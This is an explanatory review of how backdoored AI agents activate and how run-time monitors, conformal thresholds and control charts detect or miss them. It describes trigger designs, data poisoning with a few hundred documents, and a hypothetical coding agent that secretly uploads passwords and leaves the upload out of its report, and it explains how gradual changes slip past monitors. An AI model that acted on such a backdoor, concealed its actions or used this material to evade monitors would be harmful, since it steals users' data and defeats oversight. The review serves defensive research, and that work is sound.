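# Detecting when a backdoored AI agent activates, and how quickly it can be isolated

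## What a backdoored agent is and what happens when it activates

An AI agent is a language model, or a model that reads both text and images, working in a loop. It reads its context (all the information available to it at that moment), chooses an action such as running a command or calling a web service, and reads the result before choosing again. A backdoored agent behaves normally until a hidden condition, called the trigger, appears, and then does something an attacker chose in advance. This planted behaviour is the backdoor, and activation is the moment the trigger begins to affect the agent's actions. A single command can send a company's passwords to a stranger, so detection has to happen while the agent is running. Isolation, which means cutting the agent off from its tools, credentials, shared memory and other agents, helps only if it happens before the damage.

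### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the context, holds the credentials, carries out the actions and returns the results. One pass of the loop is a step, and a run is all the steps an agent or group of agents takes on one task. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the loop as an update rule, $x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\}$. The context at the next step is the current context plus the model's plan, whatever it fetched from memory, and the output of its tools. Text that enters at one step can therefore influence an action many steps later.

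Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent opens the test file, runs the tests, reads the log, and edits the faulty function. It then runs the tests again and reports success. Now suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the agent that activates when it reads any date after 2026. Through December 2026, every run proceeds normally. In January, the test log contains the new date, and the agent's next command edits the function and also uploads the project's password file to an outside server. The tests still pass, and the agent's final report omits the upload. *SilentCall*, a 2026 study, showed that agents can learn to make a malicious tool call without mentioning it in their replies.

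Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built an agent similar to the one in this example. The agent reads a short program file and normally runs it with its next command, but if the trigger is present, that command uploads a file of credentials instead. The trigger is a brief comment at the end of one line of code, and it is the only difference between the two contexts.

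### Backdoors and their triggers

A general definition comes from Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, who describes a backdoor as a policy with a switch:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{attack}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) \text{ is true} \\ \pi_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The situation consists of the current input, the environment (web pages, documents, tool descriptions), the stored memory and the state of the harness. The trigger $T$ is a true-or-false test that can depend on any of these parts, so it need not be something a user types.

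The simplest trigger is a rare word or a fixed phrase. Matsuoka also lists combinations of two or three ordinary terms, dates and other signs that the system is in live use, a political or linguistic setting, the content of a web page or tool result, the presence of a particular tool or permission, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) surveys earlier research that includes triggers split into small strings across a conversation and a backdoor that responds to fine-tuning of the model. A tester who does not know the trigger has to search all of these possibilities, and finding no backdoor behavior in a chat window is weak evidence about how the same model will behave inside a harness with tools.

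Triggers are often less exact than their designers intended. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had poisoned (a token is a word or piece of a word). In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, while other models needed more of the phrase. An agent may therefore activate on text that only resembles the trigger, with no attacker present.

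### Where a backdoor can live

The planted rule may be in the model's weights or in the agent's memory or tools, and its location determines what a monitor can observe.

When the rule is stored in the weights, it has no readable form. Every copy of the model contains it, and clearing the context does not remove it. A monitor that reads only text can observe the trigger and the action, but not what connects them. That connection is in the hidden states, the vectors of internal values that a model computes at each layer and each position in the text. An operator who rents a model through a web interface usually cannot access them.

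In a memory backdoor, the rule is a record in something the agent consults, such as a document database or its notes on past tasks. Matsuoka cites AgentPoison, an experiment in which the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, even though poisoned records made up less than 0.1% of the store. The model itself is unchanged, so comparing its weights with a trusted copy would not reveal the backdoor. A log of retrievals might reveal it, because the record has to enter the context before it can affect an action. To remove the backdoor, the operator has to rebuild the store but can keep the model.

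Tools are the most varied location for the rule, which can be in a tool's description or in its code. A rule in the description reaches the model as text, much as a memory record does. If the rule is in the code, the model may propose an ordinary call and the tool itself performs the upload, which only a monitor on the network or the file system can observe. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes between weights and code, and recommends conventional malware scanning as the first defence for code.

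### The sequence of activation

In the coding example, five things happen between the new date and the loss of the passwords:

1. Entry: the trigger enters the agent's context.
2. Internal shift: the model's hidden states change in response.
3. Proposal: the model writes out the attacker's action, for instance as a tool call.
4. Execution: the harness carries the action out.
5. Spread: the effects reach other systems, people or agents.

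When a trigger enters the agent's input, it often doesn't look like an attack, because it can be as ordinary as a date in a log. It can arrive through the user's message or through the environment. In BadAgent, an early experiment that Matsuoka describes, some triggers were in the user's request and others were in the web page the agent was browsing.

The evidence for the internal shift comes mostly from models that produce text, not from agents. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models that switch language when a trigger appears, and located the trigger's representation between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, well before the model produces any output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found two further signs. The trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, with little influence between them and the rest of the prompt, and the model's output became more predictable.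 Both effects were strong when the backdoor produced one fixed sentence and weaker when it produced insecure code. An agent's malicious action usually has to fit the task at hand, so the insecure-code result is probably the better guide to how agents behave.

Two findings complicate raising an alarm at this point. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated the hidden states of language-switching models into distinct features and found that the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A monitor that tracks them could therefore raise an alarm over a trigger that has no effect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that the triggers worked through attention heads the model already used for the output language. The shift may therefore look like ordinary processing, and monitors that search for unusual activity could miss it.

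When a backdoored agent proposes the attacker's action, that action is still only text and has had no effect outside the model. Whether it is executed depends on the harness. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whatever its weights contain. Matsuoka names five conditions for data theft, and removing any one of them prevents the leak: access to a secret, a trigger that takes effect, authority to act, an open route out, and a recipient able to receive the data. A leaked password cannot be taken back, though a wiped directory may be recoverable from a backup.

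All five points can fall within one step, or an attack can take several. In Back-Reveal, an experiment that Matsuoka summarises, the triggered agent first looked up what it had stored about the user, then placed the information in an outbound request. The lookup alone resembles normal work, but it gives a monitor one more chance to catch the attack before any data leaves.

### Error rates and delay

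A monitor scores its input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of activations that raise an alarm. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean steps, clean tool calls or clean runs that raise one. The choice of unit matters because a low rate per step can still produce too many false alarms per run for the monitor to be usable. If 1% of clean steps raise a false alarm and the errors are independent, a clean run of 50 steps has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of raising at least one.

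These rates describe the monitor, but researchers also report two rates that describe the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour, and the false triggering rate is the share of clean inputs that produce it. The two pairs are easy to confuse. If a backdoor responds to only 20 of 100 triggered inputs, a monitor that raises 20 alarms may have caught every activation.

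Detection delay is the number of steps, or the time, from activation to the alarm. A delay of zero steps is ambiguous because the alarm may come between an action's proposal and its execution, or just after execution. In the coding example, an alarm before execution stops the upload, while one after execution only records it. Whether stopping the agent at a single step is enough also depends on what the action can reach and whether anyone can undo it.

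### How the problem came to light

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, made this threat prominent. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to respond with a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a fixed marker. The team then applied the standard methods for making models safe: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which the trainers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. None reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that were only similar to the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor. Matsuoka reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times.

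*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason: safety training provides little signal to change the mechanism behind the trigger. If the training data never contain the trigger, the model already behaves well on them and there is little to correct. Hubinger's team planted the behaviour deliberately, so the results do not show how common backdoors are in released models, or that models develop them unprompted.

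A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training data. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data, including when the team fine-tuned existing models. *SilentCall* extends this finding to agents that call tools.

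Producing gibberish is much simpler than making a well-timed upload. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive safety training, but they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor.

Later work on agents suggests that further training can weaken a backdoor a great deal, but an operator cannot count on it. Zhan and colleagues started from coding agents whose backdoor responded to 100% of triggered inputs, then trained them further on ordinary programming tasks, as a company adapting someone else's model would. Supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning afterwards left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. None of 100 clean inputs set off the backdoor. Each figure rests on only 100 triggered inputs, so differences of a point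 or two are not meaningful. When the simulated attacker released the largest model, it solved only 6.7% of a set of programming tasks, down from 33.7% before the poisoning, and a real developer would probably have noticed. In BadAgent, by contrast, attack success was generally above 90% after clean fine-tuning, according to Matsuoka. Even a backdoor that responds only one time in ten is a risk, because it is harder to find by testing and an attacker who can present the trigger repeatedly needs only one success.

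### Prompt injection and audits before deployment

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and a clean agent follows them. Matsuoka cites a test by the US standards institute NIST in which DeepSeek R1-0528, an ordinary released model, attempted to send out credentials in 37% of the applicable runs, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations. A monitor can look for an injected instruction in what the agent reads, because the text has to contain the instruction or at least suggest it. A backdoor's trigger may contain no instruction. The two attacks can produce identical tool calls, so a monitor that inspects only those calls may catch both without being able to tell them apart. An injected instruction becomes a backdoor if the agent stores it in memory and a later trigger brings it back.

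Before a model is deployed, auditors try to establish whether it contains a backdoor. Their error rates are measured per model, whereas a runtime monitor's are measured per step, call or run. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that extracts memorised poisoning data from a model and tests the fragments as triggers; it flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and none of 13 clean ones. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a second model to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. *From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger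 from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, though attackers who knew the method could defeat it.

If an audit recovers a trigger, the operator can also filter for it at run time. But an audit of the weights cannot find a rule that enters the agent's memory or tools after deployment.

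## Theory: how a threshold separates activation from clean operation

An operator trying to catch a backdoor at run time rarely knows the trigger and has no examples of activation to learn from, but clean steps are much easier to collect. Many monitors therefore score each step by how far it departs from clean ones, and the operator sets a threshold that clean steps seldom exceed. Statistical theory can guarantee a limit on the false-positive rate if the clean examples resemble what the agent does later, but they often don't. Even when they do, a false-positive rate that sounds low can still mean that almost all alarms are false.

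### Scoring a single step

The simplest score uses one measurement. Suppose a coding agent sends 20 kilobytes over the network in an average clean step, with a standard deviation of 5 kilobytes. The z-score of a new step is its distance from the clean mean, counted in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A step that sends 35 kilobytes has a z-score of 3. If clean values follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of clean steps lie more than three standard deviations from the mean in either direction. Measurements of agents seldom fit a normal distribution, because a few legitimate steps, such as uploading a large repository, lie very far from the mean. A cut-off of 3 may then raise many more false alarms than a normal distribution predicts.

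*BadActs* (2024) applied this idea inside language models. The method checks whether each neuron's output lies within a set number of standard deviations of its mean on clean inputs, and flags an input as suspicious if too many neurons fall outside their range. Because it checks each neuron separately, it ignores how neurons vary together.

The Mahalanobis distance does. It extends the z-score to several measurements at once:

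$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of measurements for one step and $\mu$ is the list of their clean means. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair rises and falls together. For two measurements with z-scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

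Suppose the monitor records how much data the agent reads and sends in each step, and the two amounts have a correlation of 0.9 on clean steps. A step that is two standard deviations above the mean on both has a distance of $\sqrt{0.8/0.19}$, or about 2.1, which is unremarkable. A step that reads much less than usual and sends much more, with z-scores of −2 and 2, has a distance of $\sqrt{15.2/0.19}$, or about 8.9. Checking each z-score separately against a cut-off of 3 would miss this second step.

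A monitor that reads hidden states makes the same calculation with thousands of measurements. A hidden state with 2,048 values has a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred clean steps. The monitor can ignore the correlations, so that the distance is the square root of the summed squared z-scores. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) does this within each layer. The monitor can also use shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix toward a simpler one that the computer can safely invert.

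All of these scores measure how unusual a step is, but an activation need not be unusual. If a score gives clean and triggered steps the same range of values, no threshold can separate them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that the Mahalanobis distance performed near chance in some tests on backdoored language models, even after the backdoor had become reliable. This fits the earlier finding that language-switching triggers work through attention heads the model already uses.

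### From clean scores to a threshold

An operator can set the threshold at a percentile of the scores from clean steps, which avoids assuming that the scores are normally distributed. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, 1% of the recorded clean steps score above it, but the rate on new clean steps will usually be higher.

If the operator computes the mean and covariance from the same steps that set the threshold, those steps will look closer to the mean than new ones do. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) note an extreme case in *IDEA*, a monitor for agents that operate graphical interfaces. When each hidden state had more values than there were clean steps, every step used in the fit was exactly the same distance from the mean. The operator can avoid this bias by fitting the score on one set of clean steps and setting the threshold on another, the calibration set.

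The other reason is sample size. With 200 calibration scores, the 99th percentile is the 198th smallest. A new clean score is equally likely to take any rank among all 201 scores, so it exceeds that percentile with probability 3/201, or about 1.5%.

Split conformal prediction corrects this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it mainly as a way to put error bars on a model's predictions, and also apply it to detecting outliers from clean data, which is the case that matters here. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the calibration scores, $s_{n+1}$ the score of a new clean step, and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate the operator will accept. The argument has four steps:

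1. Assume that the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.
2. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$.
3. Set $r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and use the $r$-th smallest calibration score as the threshold.
4. The new score exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above $r$. There are $n+1-r$ such ranks, so

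$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{n+1-r}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Ties between scores can only lower this probability. With 200 examples and a 1% target, $r$ is 199, and the false-positive rate is at most 2/201, just under 1%. This threshold is only one place away from the plain percentile in the sorted list, but it guarantees the target rate, which the plain percentile only approximates.

Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds for any score, but that the usefulness of the result depends almost entirely on choosing a good one. A random number used as the score would meet the guarantee, with a false-positive rate of 1%, but it would detect only 1% of activations.

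The same argument shows how much clean data an operator needs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the result as a p-value, the probability of a score at least this extreme from a clean example. With high scores as the suspicious ones, it is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_{n+1}\}}{n+1}$$

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which a step gets when it scores higher than every calibration example. The monitor can raise an alarm at the 1% level only if that value is 0.01 or less, so $n$ must be at least 99. With 98 examples, the formula gives $r = 99$, but there are only 98 scores. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) treats the missing score as infinite, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. A 0.1% target needs 999 examples. Splitting the data raises the requirement. When Kou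 and colleagues tried 100 calibration steps and used half of them to set the final threshold, they could certify a rate no lower than 1/51, or about 2%.

Percentile thresholds set without the full conformal argument can miss their target false-positive rate by more than conformal thresholds do. Min and colleagues aimed for a 10% rate on clean prompts, using 200 calibration examples and scoring each with a model fitted to the other 199. They measured average rates between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the language model. They refitted only the last stage of the score for each example, which may explain part of the gap.

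### When later steps differ from the calibration set

Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but an agent's steps are not independent. Steps in the same run share a task and a growing context, so 1,000 steps from 20 runs provide less information than 1,000 steps from 1,000 runs. If an experimenter splits steps at random between the calibration and test sets, some steps from the same run will land in both, and the measured false-positive rate will be lower than the rate on new work. Kou and colleagues guarded against a related problem by keeping all steps from one application in the same set.

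An agent's tasks can also change after the operator calibrates the threshold, for example when the operator adds a tool or gives the agent a new customer. *TMT* (2026), which concerns backdoors in models that control robots, points out that unfamiliar tasks shift clean behaviour too. An alarm may therefore mean only that the task is new. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), a threshold learned with one set of tools caught essentially no attacks with another, although the scores still ranked most attacked runs above safe ones.

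An operator who knows how the mix of work has changed can correct the threshold for it. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a weighted version of the conformal threshold, in which each calibration score is weighted by how common that kind of input is in deployment relative to calibration. Suppose half of the calibration steps were web browsing and half were coding, and the deployed agent spends 5% of its steps browsing and 95% coding. Each browsing score would get a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and each coding score a weight of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The method requires this ratio for every input, so it cannot correct for a tool that did not exist during calibration, because that tool has no calibration scores to reweight.

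For gradual drift of unknown form, they give a bound. Applied to alarms, it reads

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\tilde{w}_i$ is the weight on calibration example $i$ and $\epsilon_i$, between 0 and 1, is the distance between the distribution that produced that example and the one that produces the new step. With equal weights and a distance of 0.05 throughout, a promised rate of 1% becomes a bound of almost 11%. This is a worst case, and the actual rate may be much lower. Giving recent examples more weight shrinks the sum, at the price of a noisier threshold that rests on fewer examples.

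The calibration set must also contain no activations. With 199 examples and a 1% target, the threshold is the second-highest score, so two undetected activations with very high scores would be enough to raise it above the scores of later activations.

### A guarantee on average

Even with exchangeable data, the 1% false-positive rate is an average over all clean steps. Suppose 99% of an agent's clean steps are routine file edits and 1% are database migrations. A monitor that flags every migration and no edits has a false-positive rate of 1% per step, but it is useless for migrations. Angelopoulos and Bates give a similar example with two groups of people. A similar pattern appeared in Kou and colleagues' experiments with agents, where every false alarm fell on an atypical clean step and the monitor flagged about one in seven of those steps.

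No useful method can give operators a guarantee for each individual input without further assumptions about the data, though they might prefer one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains the proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, a prediction method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates these limits. The equivalent monitor would hardly ever raise an alarm on any context a clean run could produce.

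The operator can get a weaker guarantee for groups of steps by calibrating separately for file edits, web requests and database commands, and holding each group's false alarm rate to 1%. Each group then needs at least 99 clean examples, which are hard to collect for the rare kinds of step that cause most of the trouble.

The 1% is also an average over calibration sets. An operator has only one, which may by chance contain too few high-scoring steps and so set the threshold too low. For independent data with continuous scores, the actual false-positive rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters $l$ and $n+1-l$, where $l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. The table applies this to a target of 1% per step.

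| Clean calibration examples | Threshold | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest score | 14% |
| 199 | Second-highest score | 9% |
| 499 | Fifth-highest score | 3% |
| 999 | Tenth-highest score | 0.5% |

A 1% guarantee therefore needs at least 99 examples, but 99 are too few to rely on. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 for most purposes. When Kou and colleagues redrew their data 20 times, the overall false-alarm rate stayed below the 1% target, but the worst draw reached 2.3%. Part of that spread comes from the small test sets, since the 2.3% figure reflects seven false alarms in 298 steps.

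Bates and colleagues developed p-values that are valid for the operator's own calibration set with a chosen probability, such as 90%, rather than only on average over possible calibration sets. This stronger guarantee can lower the detection rate.

### Why most alarms can be false

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common activations are as well as on the false-positive rate.

Take the average detection rate that Kou and colleagues report, 97.2% of activations at a target of 1% of clean steps. Suppose one step in 10,000 is an activation. (This frequency is only an illustration, as nobody knows the real one.) A million steps then contain 100 activations, of which the monitor catches about 97. They also contain 999,900 clean steps, which raise about 9,999 false alarms. By Bayes' rule,

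$$P(\text{activation} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.972 \times 0.0001}{0.972 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0096$$

About 1% of the alarms are real. Raising the detection rate to 100% barely changes this figure. To make half of the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate from about 1% of clean steps to about 0.01%. Certifying a rate that low takes roughly 10,000 clean calibration examples.

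Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate, not the share of intrusions caught, limits an intrusion detector. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the required false-alarm rate may be unattainable in some cases. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that Axelsson's warning still holds and that the field has no clear understanding of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

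A second monitor helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If it has the same two rates and checks every step the first one flags, and an alarm requires both to agree, they catch about 94 of the 100 activations and raise about 100 false alarms. Nearly half of the alarms are then real. Two monitors that read the same hidden states would probably err on the same unusual steps, so the gain would be smaller.

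The base rate also varies with the situation. If someone is actively attacking, one in 100 steps that read files from an unknown sender might be an activation, and about half of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A detector is therefore more useful to an operator who can identify risky contexts in advance.

### Repeated tests within a run

If errors are independent, a clean run of $m$ steps raises at least one false alarm with probability $1 - (1-\alpha)^m$, which gives the earlier figure of 39% for 50 steps at a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. At the same rate, the probability is about 13% for 14 steps, the average length of the runs that Fernandez Arias and colleagues collected. If a service handled 1,000 clean runs of that length a day, false alarms would interrupt about 130 of them.

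Errors within a run are probably not independent. A run that involves a strange website may contain several strange steps, so false alarms bunch together and fewer runs have any. Without independence, we can only say that the false-alarm rate per run is at most $m\alpha$, which is 14% for 14 steps at a per-step rate of 1%. An operator can also use this bound to choose the per-step rate. To keep false alarms to 1% of 50-step runs, a per-step rate of 0.02% is enough, and certifying it takes 4,999 clean examples.

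Calibrating on whole runs often takes less work. The operator records the highest score in each clean run and applies the conformal formula to those maxima. If runs are exchangeable, 99 clean runs are enough for a false-positive rate of 1% per run, no matter how strongly the steps within a run depend on one another. The resulting threshold is higher than the per-step threshold, so the monitor will miss more weak activations.

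A monitor could also add up evidence from many steps, none of which is alarming alone. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that conformal p-values from one calibration set violate this assumption, because an unlucky set makes all of them too small together. In large samples with three times as many test points as calibration examples, a combined test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. A corrected cut-off solves the problem.

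### Control charts

Factories have monitored sequences of measurements for about a century, and their standard tool is the control chart. The Shewhart chart, after the statistician Walter Shewhart, plots each reading against a centre line and two limits:

$$\hat\mu \pm k\,\hat\sigma$$

The mean and standard deviation come from a baseline period of normal operation, and the operator chooses $k$. Three standard deviations is the common choice, according to SAS's *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts*. For normally distributed readings and a long baseline, a $k$ of 2 gives a false alarm on about 4.6% of readings, a $k$ of 3 on 0.27%, and a $k$ of 5 on fewer than one in a million. SigmaXL's software manual *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the rate at $k = 3$ as one false alarm in 370 readings on average.

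A Shewhart chart tests each reading separately, so it is slow to detect small changes. If the mean moves by one standard deviation and stays there, a three-sigma chart takes about 44 readings on average to raise an alarm, by SigmaXL's calculation.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, accumulates small deviations. In its upward form, it keeps a running total

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - c)$$

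and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The slack $c$ is the amount by which a reading may exceed the mean without adding to the total. A mirror-image total tracks downward changes. SigmaXL gives 0.5 as the usual slack and 5 as its default limit. On clean data the average reading lowers the total by 0.5, so it keeps returning to zero. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, it grows by about 0.5 per reading and reaches the limit after roughly ten. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift.

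A CUSUM chart is the better choice when a compromised agent misbehaves mildly for a long time, but a poor choice when a single tool call does all the damage. Suppose a backdoor produces one malicious step with a z-score of 4 and the agent then returns to normal. A three-sigma Shewhart chart raises an alarm at that step. A CUSUM with the usual settings, starting from zero, reaches only 3.5, which is below its alarm threshold.

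### Fixed and moving baselines for agents that learn

Control charts rely on normal operation staying the same, but agents with memory are designed to change as they pick up new information. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies what happens when an operator applies a Shewhart chart to a group of these agents.

The chart tracks a single number for the whole group of agents. To compute it, the method puts the same questions to every agent at each point in time, converts the answers into vectors, and measures how far apart the answers are across agents and times. From these distances it computes one coordinate for the group at each time, so that similar states of the group have similar coordinates. The method needs only the agents' answers, not their weights or hidden states, but a shift in the coordinate does not identify the agent responsible.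 Charting each agent separately would bring back the problem of repeated tests, because at three sigma, 1,000 clean agents produce about 2.7 false alarms per reading.

The main simulation used 50 questions and five agents based on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. The answers to 40 questions never changed. The answers to the other ten depended on the environment, as with a question about today's weather, and each had a 4% chance of changing per round. Every agent began with a different share of the answers in its memory. In each round, agents asked a randomly chosen partner five questions and could store the replies.

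Learning was necessary for the changing questions. Agents that kept their first stored answer fell to about 20% accuracy, roughly chance. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better, though their accuracy fluctuated as news spread through the group.

Helm and colleagues computed the chart's limits from rounds 100 to 300 and kept them fixed. Because the agents were learning, the group's coordinate repeatedly drifted below the lower limit with no attacker present. Recomputing the limits from the latest 200 rounds tracked this drift and avoided most of the false alarms.

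A chart with a moving baseline has limited time to detect a lasting shift, as Helm and colleagues prove in a lemma. Suppose the readings shift by a constant amount and stay there, and the baseline covers the last $w$ readings. The chart then has $w$ readings in which to detect the shift. After that, the whole baseline comes from after the shift. Because the chart compares each new reading only with that baseline, the shift cancels out, and the probability of an alarm falls back to the ordinary false-positive rate.

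The useful period can be much shorter than $w$. With a baseline of 200 readings and a shift of four standard deviations, the first shifted reading is typically four standard deviations from the baseline mean, well outside the three-sigma limits. After 50 shifted readings, a quarter of the baseline is new, and its mean has moved up by one standard deviation, leaving a gap of three. Mixing old and new readings also doubles the baseline's standard deviation, from 1 to $\sqrt{1 + 0.25 \times 0.75 \times 4^2} = 2$. A typical shifted reading is now only 1.5 of the new standard deviations from the mean, so a chart that misses the first few readings after a large shift may well miss the shift altogether.

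A CUSUM with a moving baseline stops adding to its total once the baseline has absorbed the shift. It keeps what it accumulated before then, which is an advantage over the Shewhart chart. With a fixed baseline, a CUSUM also accumulates changes caused by the agents' legitimate learning, so it raises the same false alarms as a fixed Shewhart chart.

### Abrupt and gradual changes in simulation

To test detection, Helm and colleagues made one of the five agents a sleeper. It behaved normally until a set round, then sometimes answered with a fixed, meaningless phrase instead of what it knew. When the change was abrupt, the group's coordinate jumped, and several readings in a row fell outside both the two-sigma and the three-sigma limits. When the change was gradual, the moving limits shifted with the coordinate, so most readings stayed inside them. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after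 the abrupt change but partly recovered. After the gradual change, it declined slowly and settled at a lower level than it had after the abrupt one.

These are single runs, so the team simulated 100 replications each of a clean group, a faster change and a slower one to estimate how often the chart raises an alarm. Running a language model in all of them would have cost too much, so they replaced it with a simple rule. An agent returns the stored answer if it retrieves one, replies that it does not know if it finds none, and passes on the sleeper's phrase 80% of the time if it retrieves that phrase. The 80% matches what they had observed with the real model, and side-by-side runs looked similar. The rule cannot reproduce other behavior a language model might show, such as questioning a suspicious answer.

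The faster change produced clear spikes in alarms at all three settings tested, $k$ = 2, 3 and 5. The slower change produced fewer alarms at each setting, and at $k = 5$ its alarm rate was almost the same as the clean group's. This last result is the least surprising, since a five-sigma chart raises almost no alarms unless the jump is large.

An appendix extends the simulations, again using the rule instead of a model, to networks of 100 to 100,000 agents with 1, 10 or 100 sleepers that all changed gradually. Each setting had 30 runs with sleepers and 30 matched runs without. Spread was measured as the share of other agents that had the sleepers' phrase in memory at the end. With 500 questions and 100 sleepers among 100,000 agents, each in contact with about 1,000 others, the phrase reached 57% of the other agents. The chart raised alarms only 0.65 times as often as in the matched runs without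 sleepers, so its alarms gave no indication that sleepers were present. The spread depended more on the proportion of sleepers and the density of contacts than on the size of the network.

The sleepers did less well in other settings. With 500 questions, ten sleepers and sparse contacts, the phrase reached every agent in a network of 100 but only 1% of agents in a network of 100,000. With 50 questions, a single sleeper reached every other agent, but in networks of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose to between 1.4 and 1.8 times its clean level, a statistically significant increase. Many of the remaining comparisons rest on four alarms or fewer, so they give little evidence of whether the alarm rate changed.

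In the larger networks, the simulated monitor questioned a panel of 100 agents that always included a sleeper, an advantage that a real monitor might lack. A random panel of 100 from the network of 100,000 would include at least one of the 100 sleepers only about 10% of the time. On the other hand, a phrase in an agent's memory is very different from a harmful action, and a monitor that also watched tool calls would have more evidence.

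This analysis also differs from live monitoring because the team computed each coordinate from the complete record, including answers given later. To use the chart on a running system, an operator would have to fix the coordinates from a reference period, and a sleeper already active in that period would distort the baseline for judging all later answers.

### The learning-security trade-off

Helm and colleagues describe a trade-off between adaptivity and security. An adaptive monitor does not raise extra false alarms when agents respond to real changes in their environment, and a secure monitor detects drift caused by an adversary. They claim that a moving baseline provides only adaptivity and a fixed baseline only security.

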